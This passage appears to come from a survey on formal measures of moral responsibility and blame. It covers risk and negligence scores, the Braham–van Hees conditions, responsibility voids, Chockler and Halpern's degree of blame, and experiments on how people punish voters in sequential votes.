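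Ignorance is a weaker excuse for someone who could have found out the truth. Heitzig and Hiller add an option to investigate before deciding whether to heat the Earth. If humanity declines to investigate, it scores 1 on both the worst-case and risk measures, whatever it does next. Heitzig and Hiller do not report the negligence score for this version, but the definition implies that it is 0, so a person who chooses to stay ignorant and then causes a disaster bears no responsibility under that measure. This is because risk is calculated in each scenario using the best strategy for that scenario alone, and someone who has not investigated could still choose correctly by luck. Declining to investigate therefore seems to carry no risk, and afterwards heating and not heating carry the same risk.

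### Scoring decisions and combining the scores

Hiller and colleagues show that the difficulty is not specific to these formulas. They first score each decision and then combine a group's scores into one number. Three of their conditions on scores for single decisions cannot all hold:

- The same action at the same information set always has the same score.
- If one action is certain to avoid harm and every other is certain to cause it, the safe action scores 0.
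- If one action is certain to cause harm and every other is certain to avoid it, the harmful action scores 1.

The proof uses two cars approaching each other on a two-lane road. They avoid a crash only if both drivers swerve to their own right or both to their own left. If the first driver has gone right, going right is the second driver's only safe action and must score 0. If the first has gone left, going right is the second driver's only harmful action and must score 1. But the second driver does not know which way the first has gone, so the first condition requires the two scores to be equal.

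The guarantee measure fails the first condition, the risk measure fails the second, and the negligence measure fails the third. Hiller and colleagues would rather keep the first, because they think responsibility should not depend on facts a person could not know. All three measures meet weaker versions of the other two conditions, which apply only when an action has the same effect at every node of the information set.

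The conflict remains when whole outcomes are assessed. If an action must score the same throughout an information set, no measure can both rule out responsibility gaps and always leave people a way to stay blameless. Anyone measuring responsibility therefore has to decide which requirement matters more.

Hiller and colleagues also replace the sum used in the 2020 paper, which can exceed 1. Suppose a bystander hesitates to rescue a swimmer, who has a 30% chance of drowning in the meantime. The swimmer is still afloat when the bystander gets a second chance, but he then walks away. He scores 0.3 for hesitating and 1 for walking away, or 1.3 in total. Their "modified product" combines scores *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ as

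1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ).

Each new score applies only to the rest of the scale, so the bystander's total is 1. If a machine operator ignores a warning twice, with a 90% chance of irreversible damage each time, the operator's total is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.99. A later repair does not reduce this total.

Of all the ways of combining scores that Hiller and colleagues allow, only this formula meets four conditions. The total must change linearly with each score and must not depend on who made which decision or when. A score of 0 must not change the total, and a single score of 1 must make the total 1. They recommend using the formula with the risk measure to rule out gaps, or with the negligence measure to ensure people can avoid responsibility.

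### An application to climate policy

Hiller and Heitzig apply the risk and negligence measures to a small model of carbon emissions from 2018 to 2040. The European Union and the United States, treated as one player, choose between keeping emissions at 2017 levels and cutting them to their per-capita share of the remaining carbon budget. China makes the same choice without knowing what they chose, and the rest of the world then chooses knowing both decisions. The harm is warming of at least 1.5°C.

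| Total emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Probability of at least 1.5°C of warming |
|---|---|
| Up to 420 | 0–34% |
| 420–580 | 35–50% |
| Over 580 | 51–100% |

An ambiguity node represents each range, with one branch for its lowest probability and one for its highest. Both measures give the same results. A player that cuts its emissions scores 0. If they continue as before, the EU and the United States each score 50% and China scores 66%. China's score comes from the scenario in which everyone else cuts emissions and the true probability is at the top of its range, so China raises the probability from 34% to 100% by continuing as before. The largest increase that the EU or the United States can cause is from 50% to 100%, if China cuts its emissions and the rest of the world does not.

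The difference between the two scores depends on a rounding decision. If only the EU and the United States continue as before, the paper's figures add up to 207 + 83.5 + 289.9 = 580.4 billion tonnes, just over the limit, but Hiller and Heitzig place this case in the middle range. If they had placed it in the top range, the EU and the United States would have scored 66% too. The decision matters this much because the model changes probability in steps, even though the measures respond smoothly to changes in probability.

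Hiller and Heitzig say that the NESS test would also hold every high emitter responsible, but would not distinguish degrees of responsibility. Under the version for game trees, however, nobody would be a cause of the warming. Even if everyone continues as before, the tree still contains an outcome without warming, so no set of decisions is sufficient for it.

### Does raising a probability cause the harm?

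The main objection to this approach, which Lewis made with his two-bomb example, is that a person can raise the probability of a harm without causing it. The added risk may not result in harm, which Hiller and colleagues call "fizzling", or something else may cause the harm first.

Hiller and colleagues accept the objection and follow the legal philosopher Michael Moore in treating the two as separate grounds for responsibility. Criminal law supports this view, because it punishes attempted murder even when nobody dies. Their position is better than the one in Hiller and Heitzig's paper of the same year, which still calls an event a cause to the degree that it raised the probability of the outcome.

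If the grounds are separate, the graded measures cannot replace a test of causation. Suppose two people each fire a possibly loaded gun at a different victim, and only one gun is loaded. The risk measure gives both people a score of 1. That may be the right judgement of their choices, but only one has killed somebody, and the score does not show which. The measure also assigns responsibility for an event that never happened, which makes more sense as responsibility for taking a risk than for an outcome.

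### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work assigns numbers to responsibility without measuring added risk. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) gives responsibility values to the states of a modelled system instead of to people's choices, and uses them to locate faults. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) studies four conditions on numerical shares of responsibility in groups of humans and artificial agents, and shows that none follows from the others. In one of its examples, a hundred agents can each bear at most a hundredth of the responsibility. Their shares add up to 1 but none is substantial, so a formula can assign all the responsibility and still leave no one clearly answerable.

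Mu and Najib combine added probability with the Shapley value. In their example, two cars approach a junction in snow, and neither driver brakes. Braking would have failed to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The cars crash unless at least one stops.

To find the contribution of a group of players, Mu and Najib fix that group's strategies and let everyone else do their best to prevent the crash. The probability of a crash is then 0.12 if both drivers are free to brake, 0.6 if only car 1's strategy is fixed, 0.2 if only car 2's is fixed and 1 if both are. The Shapley value averages what each driver adds over the two possible orders:

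- Car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88, the difference between the actual 100% probability of a crash and the 12% probability if both cars had braked.

In this example, Mu and Najib's new measure gives each driver the average of their scores under two older measures. The guarantee measure gives the drivers 0.48 and 0.08 because it is based on the case in which the other driver brakes. The risk measure gives them 0.8 and 0.4 because it is based on the most damaging case, in which the other driver does not brake.

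## From causing an outcome to being blamed for it

A nurse who unknowingly injects a poisoned drug causes her patient's death and makes it far more likely, yet hardly anyone would blame her. Blame also depends on whether a person chose freely, what she knew and what else she could reasonably have done.

Braham and van Hees combine these points in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, which they drafted in 2009 and published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 2012. Beckers calls their work the most influential formal account of responsibility to cover both causation and knowledge.

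### Agency, causation and avoidance

Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if and only if she meets three conditions:

- *Agency:* her conduct resulted from a suitably autonomous choice.
- *Causation:* her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome.
- *Avoidance:* she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The agency condition is weak, requiring only that a person can plan, respond to reasons and control what she does. A sleepwalker fails it. A driver who gives up his car to an armed carjacker meets it, since he makes a sensible choice under threat. If the carjacker then uses the car in a bank robbery that injures people, the driver is not responsible under the third condition, because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life.

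Braham and van Hees apply the NESS test to whole strategies for the causal condition. They define a strategy's *avoidance potential* for the avoidance condition. In the 2009 draft, this is the number of ways the other players might rationally act such that the player using the strategy would not be a cause of the event. Their later work weights each way by its probability. A player is responsible if she is a cause of the event and a reasonable alternative strategy had a higher avoidance potential.

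Take member 1 of the committee, who votes for the harmful proposal U in the secret ballot.

| How members 2 and 3 vote | Is member 1 a cause of U passing if she votes for it? | And if she votes against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both for | Yes | No |
| 2 for, 3 against | Yes | No |
| 2 against, 3 for | Yes | No |
| Both against | No, U fails | No, U fails |

If she thinks the four rows are equally likely, voting for U has an avoidance potential of 1/4 and voting against it has an avoidance potential of 1. She and the other two members are therefore all responsible when U passes unanimously, although none of them could have stopped it alone.

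The condition requires that the agent could have avoided *contributing* to the outcome, which is a weaker requirement than that he could have prevented it. In another example, two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but he is responsible because he could have avoided contributing to the death by not firing.

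One worry is that this rewards people merely for avoiding personal involvement in harm. McHugh (2020), in *Moral Responsibility*, points out that someone who steps aside may leave the act to another person who will do it more harmfully, and gives Norway's oil industry as an example.

Treating a whole strategy as one condition can also give the wrong result when players react to one another. In a case Braham and van Hees discuss, one assassin can poison a victim in the morning and another can shoot him in the afternoon. The second can see whether the victim has taken poison, and plans to shoot only if he has not. The first uses the poison, so the second never fires. But the second assassin's plan guaranteed the death by itself, so he counts as a cause under the NESS test. Braham and van Hees agree that this is wrong, and say that the test should be applied to the game tree in such cases.

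Even in the tree, the original reading of Heitzig and Hiller's definition still makes the second assassin a cause. Under that reading, his decision is "hold fire after seeing the poison", which is sufficient for the death because it occurs only in outcomes where the victim dies. The partial-plan and action-type readings both clear him, because the poison is enough to kill and holding fire adds nothing to it.

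### When nobody is responsible, and when responsibility splits

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can be responsible for a decision when none of its members is. In his example, three employees decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. They vote on three questions and go ahead only if a majority says yes to each.

Employee A thinks the pay cut would be unbearable, B doubts that the device would work, and C does not believe that the danger is serious. Each therefore opposes the plan but votes yes on the other two questions, so every question gets two yes votes and the pay cut goes ahead. Braham and van Hees reply that Pettit does not consider whether it is reasonable to vote against one's own beliefs. If it is, each employee could have made sure not to contribute by voting no on every question, so all three are responsible. If it is unreasonable because it is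 dishonest, none of them had a better option and nobody is responsible.

*Responsibility Voids* (2011) calls the second case a normative void. It also describes epistemic voids, which arise when people have justified but false beliefs about what the others will do. For instance, if each committee member has good reason to be certain that the other two will vote against U, voting for it seems to carry no chance of contributing. If all three then vote for U, nobody is responsible.

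Braham and van Hees first thought such voids too unusual to matter much in committees, but in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) they accept that voids are harder to dismiss elsewhere. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each must guess between a station and a café, with the other equally likely to go to either, and they guess differently. Neither had an option with a smaller chance of contributing to the failure, so neither is responsible for it. But if one friend had thought the other more likely to choose the station and gone to the café anyway, she would be responsible.

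Responsibility can also "fragment", meaning that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's votes are tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but she is not responsible for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist.

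Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure with at least three possible outcomes never leaves a void and never splits responsibility, one player must be a dictator, able to force any outcome she likes. Their proof starts with everyone choosing the strategy most likely to help candidate *x*. If *x* lost, somebody would have to be responsible, since there are no voids. But everyone has done their best to avoid contributing to *x*'s defeat, so nobody can be responsible for it, and *x* must win. The whole group can therefore force *x*. The rest of the proof uses the ban on split responsibility to shrink this group until one person is left.

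The proof assumes that the strategy most likely to contribute to a result is also the least likely to contribute to its opposite, and Braham and van Hees leave open exactly when this holds. The theorem guarantees a void or a split only on *some* play, and that play may be improbable. The theorem does not apply to our committee, whose vote has only two results. If each member thinks the others equally likely to vote either way, everyone who voted for the winning side is responsible for the result and nobody else is, so there is neither a void nor a split.

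Braham and van Hees would rather accept split responsibility than voids or dictators, but they think it invites disputes about who is more responsible and can leave people responsible for outcomes at odds with what they value. For example, Floridians who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 US presidential election were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because a vote for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it.

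Under the NESS test, the Gore voters were also causes of Bush's victory. If enough of them had voted for Nader, Bush would have lost, so some of their votes are needed to complete a set that guarantees his win. They escape responsibility only because voting for Gore was the best way to avoid contributing to that win. If being a cause were enough for blame, almost everyone would be to blame in a three-candidate election.

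### Raising the chance of harm or the chance of causing it

Beckers agrees with the general approach but objects that one-shot games leave out indirect causation. For example, they cannot represent the fact that one assassin's bullet arrived first and the other's missed. He therefore restates the account using causal models and compares three versions. All three require that the agent had control over the action, that the action caused the outcome, and that the agent believed an alternative would have been better in some respect.

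| Version | Test of causation | What the agent believed an alternative would do |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | Direct NESS | Make it less likely that she causes the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Make the outcome less likely |
| Beckers | CNESS | Make the outcome less likely or, if it is equally likely either way, make it less likely that she causes it |

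The second version is Beckers's reconstruction from work by Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, who defined blameworthiness but not moral responsibility.

The first two versions give different results for a bomb that explodes if at least one of two switches is on. One of its detonators works only if the first switch is on and the second is off, another only if the second is on and the first is off, and a third whenever the first is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first assassin will turn on the first switch. He turns on the second, which raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. The first assassin leaves his switch off, and the bomb explodes.

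The second assassin is plainly responsible, yet he has *minimised* his chance of causing the explosion. Turning his switch on causes it only if the first switch is off, which has a 40% probability. Leaving it off would have been a cause if the first switch was on, which has a 60% probability, since one of the detonators would then have worked only because his switch was off. He is therefore cleared under Braham and van Hees's condition, but not under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

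But their condition fails when several people are each certain that the others will act. Suppose all ten members of a firing squad have live bullets and each is sure that the rest will shoot. Nobody's shot raises the probability of death, so under their condition nobody is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable, and his second clause prevents it. Each marksman meets that clause because he could have avoided being a cause without making the death more likely.

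McHugh questions whether responsibility requires causation. In one example, a motion passes only if a company's chief executive and chair both vote for it. Both vote no, and the secretary opens the chief executive's envelope first, declares the motion lost and never opens the chair's. The motion's defeat bankrupts the company. The chair's unread vote does not seem to have caused this outcome, but McHugh thinks the chair is still morally responsible, because the order in which a secretary opens envelopes should make no moral difference.

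Here a more detailed causal model leads to a less attractive moral verdict. In Braham and van Hees's simpler game, which leaves out the counting, each no vote is sufficient to defeat the motion, and both voters are causes. McHugh suggests that responsibility should require only that the person might have been a cause, as far as she could tell. He also considers holding the chair responsible only for an *attempt*, as Beckers could say of the slower assassin. He doubts this because someone who tried and failed to take the chair's seat in order to vote no also made an attempt, but does not seem responsible for the motion's defeat.

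These are all conditions for responsibility, which Beckers treats as necessary but not sufficient for blame. McHugh illustrates the difference with a family that takes a relative off life support after many years in a coma. The family meets all three of Braham and van Hees's conditions for responsibility for the death, but blameworthiness also depends on whether they acted for the best.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

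In 2004 Halpern and the computer scientist Hana Chockler proposed a way to measure how responsible each person is for an outcome. Their measure uses *N*, the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person's act. The person's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*N* + 1), or 0 if the act was not a cause.

In Halpern's example, a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five other votes would have to change before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won by 6 to 5, each of the six voters who supported the winner would have had a degree of 1. In the committee's unanimous secret ballot, one other vote must change before member 1's vote matters, so her degree is 1/2. If member 3 had voted against U, members 1 and 2 would each have had a degree of 1 and member 3 a degree of 0.

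This calculation uses the actual votes, which the members did not know. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's *degree of blame* as her expected degree of responsibility, given what she thought possible before she acted. Suppose member 1 thinks each colleague equally likely to vote for or against U, and she votes for it. There is a 1/4 chance that both colleagues also vote for it, which gives her a degree of 1/2. There is a 1/2 chance that exactly one does, which gives her a degree of 1. Otherwise U fails and her degree is 0. Her blame is

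¼ × ½ + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 5/8.

Beckers turns the other conditions into degrees as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's becomes the amount by which the act raised the probability of the outcome, and Braham and van Hees's becomes the amount by which it raised the probability of causing the outcome. His own measure adds the first to the second, after multiplying the second by a weight α. The results for member 1's vote for U depend heavily on what she expected:

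| Measure | She thinks each colleague equally likely to vote either way | She is sure both will vote for U |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 1/2 | 0 |
| Braham and van Hees, as a degree | 3/4 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern's blame | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| Beckers | 1/2 + 3α/4 | α |

When she is sure U will pass anyway, the measures assign her anything from no blame to full blame. A score of 0 is hard to accept, because if three members all foresaw a unanimous vote, none of them would be to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern avoid that result, but the degree they assign shrinks as the majority grows. If 101 people vote unanimously for a harmful proposal, each has a degree of only 1/51, so a person can reduce her share by making sure many others join in.

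Beckers's measure also depends on how predictable the other people are. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Everyone knows that the first assassin almost always shoots and the second hardly ever does. The first could expect the victim to live if he held fire, while the second could expect him to die anyway, so the measure assigns the first more responsibility. Beckers cites experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado in which people also assigned more responsibility to the agent whose act was typical when either act was enough. When the outcome needed both acts, they assigned more to the agent whose act was atypical, as the measure also predicts.

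### Does ignorance excuse?

Halpern's example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient dies. The doctor may have a degree of responsibility of 1, but if he thought the drug was safe, his degree of blame is 0. Halpern adds that courts may care more about what the doctor *should* have known. If we calculate blame from that instead of from what he actually believed, his degree of blame may be high.

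The choice between the two sets of beliefs is a moral one, and philosophers disagree about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a debate over whether a person must be aware that her conduct is wrong to be blameworthy, or whether being capable of that awareness is enough. One can argue for requiring awareness because a person cannot act to avoid a danger that never occurs to her, but this rule gives the best excuse to the people who take the least care. Carelessness is often no excuse in law. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me*, gives the example of a doctor who neglects to ask about allergies and prescribes a medicine to which her patient is allergic. Negligence of this kind can lead to civil liability and, if it is serious enough, sometimes to criminal liability.

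A game tree helps to distinguish this doctor from one who *chooses* not to find out. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance of an allergy and would follow the patient's records if he read them. He skips them to save time and prescribes the drug. By his own beliefs, skipping the records raised the probability of harm from 0 to 10%, so he is at fault for that decision under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition. His ignorance does not excuse him, because he knew the risk when he chose not to look. Under Heitzig and Hiller's negligence measure, however, he would not be at fault. A doctor who never thinks about allergies believes at every point that he is doing no harm, so we can blame him only by appealing to beliefs he ought to have had.

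Even for the first doctor, the faulty decision may not be the one that caused the harm. Under the original reading of the NESS test, with nature's moves included, the allergy and the decision "prescribe without having read the records" are sufficient for the harm. The decision to skip the records adds nothing to this set, because the decision to prescribe already implies it. An account that required the same decision to be both faulty and a cause could therefore find him blameless. It is better to require fault and causation of the person, so that an earlier fault can count against someone whose later act causes the harm.

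### The shooter with the empty gun

In the earlier example, two people each fire a gun at a different victim. Suppose each thinks their own gun is equally likely to be loaded or empty, but only one is loaded. Are the two shooters equally to blame?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made such cases famous in his essay "Moral Luck" (1979). We tend to think that people should not be judged for what they cannot control, yet we blame a killer more than someone whose attempt fails. Nagel observed that the difference between murder and attempted murder may depend on whether a bird flies into the path of the bullet.

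On Chockler and Halpern's measures, the first shooter has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the second has 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/2. Similarly, in Halpern's analysis of the ten-man firing squad with one live rifle, the man with that rifle bears all the responsibility for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Beckers, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and Braham and van Hees all make causation a condition of responsibility, so on their accounts the second shooter can't be responsible for a death.

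The case for equal blame is that both shooters made the same choice with the same information, and someone else determined which gun was loaded. Heitzig and Hiller take this side. The case against is that only one of them killed somebody. He owes the victim's family something that the other shooter owes no one, and criminal law often punishes him more severely.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman has suggested reconciling the two views by saying that the killer is to blame for *more things* than the other shooter but is not *more to blame*. This seems right to the extent that blame is a judgement of the choice. But people who think the killer is a worse offender, and not just one with more to answer for, will not accept it.

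### How people assign blame in sequential votes

*Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) reports an experiment based on the roll-call vote. In Zurich, 144 students formed groups of three voters and three receivers. The voters voted in turn on how to divide 30 points among the group, each seeing the earlier votes. An equal division gave everyone 5 points. An unequal division gave each voter 9 and each receiver 1, and needed two votes to pass. One receiver could then pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points in total from the voters, split among them as the receiver chose. All 72 receivers stated in advance how they would punish each voter after every possible sequence of votes.

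| Votes of 1, 2, 3 on the unequal division | Result | Average points taken from 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| for, for, for | Passes | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 |
| for, for, against | Passes | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 |
| for, against, for | Passes | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 |
| against, for, for | Passes | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 |
| for, against, against | Fails | 1.33, 0.10, 0.08 |
| against, for, against | Fails | 0.17, 1.43, 0.08 |
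| against, against, for | Fails | 0.06, 0.03, 0.92 |
| against, against, against | Fails | 0.08, 0.07, 0.03 |

Bartling and colleagues studied the pivotal voter, whose vote settles the result. When the unequal division passed, pivotal voters lost 2.12 points on average. Other voters who supported it lost 1.72 if the result was still open when they voted, and 0.86 if it had already passed.

These figures count against several of the formal tests. Under individual counterfactual responsibility, nobody is responsible when the first two members vote for the proposal, but receivers punished both. Baier and colleagues' strategic responsibility assigns a third of the responsibility to a member who votes against a proposal that has already passed, but receivers took only 0.26 points from her. The original reading of the NESS test does worse, since it counts her as a cause but not the first voter.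 The action-type reading fits best because, when the proposal passes, it identifies exactly the voters who supported it, and they were the only voters who lost more than half a point on average. It does not explain why pivotal voters lost more than the others.

The extra punishment for pivotal voters is also less general than it appears from the averages. The pivotal voter lost significantly more than the other voter who had supported the proposal before the outcome was decided only when she voted last, after the first two had disagreed. In those two sequences she could decide the outcome either way, which makes her a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense. That power seems to matter more than casting the vote that completes a majority.

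Receivers also punished people for harm that never happened. A first voter who supported the unequal division lost 1.33 points when both other voters opposed it, and 1.68 points when the third voter instead supported it and it passed. Most of the punishment was therefore for the vote itself, and a smaller part depended on an outcome the first voter could no longer control. On this evidence, people's reactions lie between the two sides of the debate on moral luck, closer to the side that judges the choice.

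Later studies conflict on whether people punish the pivotal voter more. The dissertation *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making* could not replicate the extra punishment, and found that how much people punished a decision depended on how unkind it was. Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Blame and praise*, did find an effect of being pivotal. Each of the three versions of their experiment had 30 voters and 30 recipients, in groups of five voters and five recipients. Recipients could punish, reward or do both. They responded mainly to how people had voted and to who was pivotal, and did not single out the first person to vote for the winning side.

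Bhatia and colleagues also tested two formal measures from economics. The first, by Bartling and Fischbacher, divides responsibility in proportion to how much each vote raised the probability of the outcome. Suppose three people vote in turn on a proposal, each vote is equally likely to go either way, and all three vote yes. The probability that the proposal passes rises from 1/2 to 3/4 with the first vote and to 1 with the second, so the first two voters bear half the responsibility each and the third bears none. The second measure, by Florian Engl, in its version for judging an act after the outcome is known, is the probability that the outcome would have been different without the act. On the same assumption, it gives the three voters 3/4, 1/2 and 0. Both measures correlated with the actual rewards and punishments, but neither predicted them better than simpler rules such as "punish those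 who voted for it".

In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) asked people to judge players who contributed one after another to a team challenge. The last player received less blame or credit if the team's result was already certain. In a second experiment, this discount applied only if the player *knew* that the result was certain. This finding favours tests that depend on what a person knew, such as Chockler and Halpern's blame, over tests based only on the order of events. It also supports McHugh's proposal, because a player who does not know the result is settled may still think her effort will matter.

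In the same first experiment, the quality of the last player's performance affected judgements even when it could no longer change the result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado conclude that people consider whether a contribution would have mattered if things had gone somewhat differently, which is close to the idea behind Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, report three more experiments consistent with this conclusion. People blamed a team member more when her complement, whose success was useful only together with hers, had succeeded than when her substitute had. The but-for test fits these findings less well. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, note that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contribution made no relevant difference.

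Expectations about blame, and about whether one's choice will matter, also affect what people do. In the Zurich experiment, some voters chose the unequal division when their own vote was decisive. About a fifth of them voted strategically when they could leave the decisive vote to someone else. Bartling and colleagues also describe an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which participants could take 10 euros, but a mouse would die if they did. When eight people chose at once, and all eight mice would die if even one person took the money, many more mice died than when each person decided the fate of one mouse. Someone who is sure that another participant will take the money does not make the deaths more likely by taking it too, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition would excuse her, although Beckers's would not.

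These experiments can't show which test is right. Receivers who take points from a voter may be expressing anger or trying to get even, and a widely shared judgement can still be unfair. People also don't share a single view that a formal test could match. Bhatia and colleagues found that some people hardly punished or rewarded anyone, some concentrated on the pivotal voter, and others responded mostly to how each person had voted.
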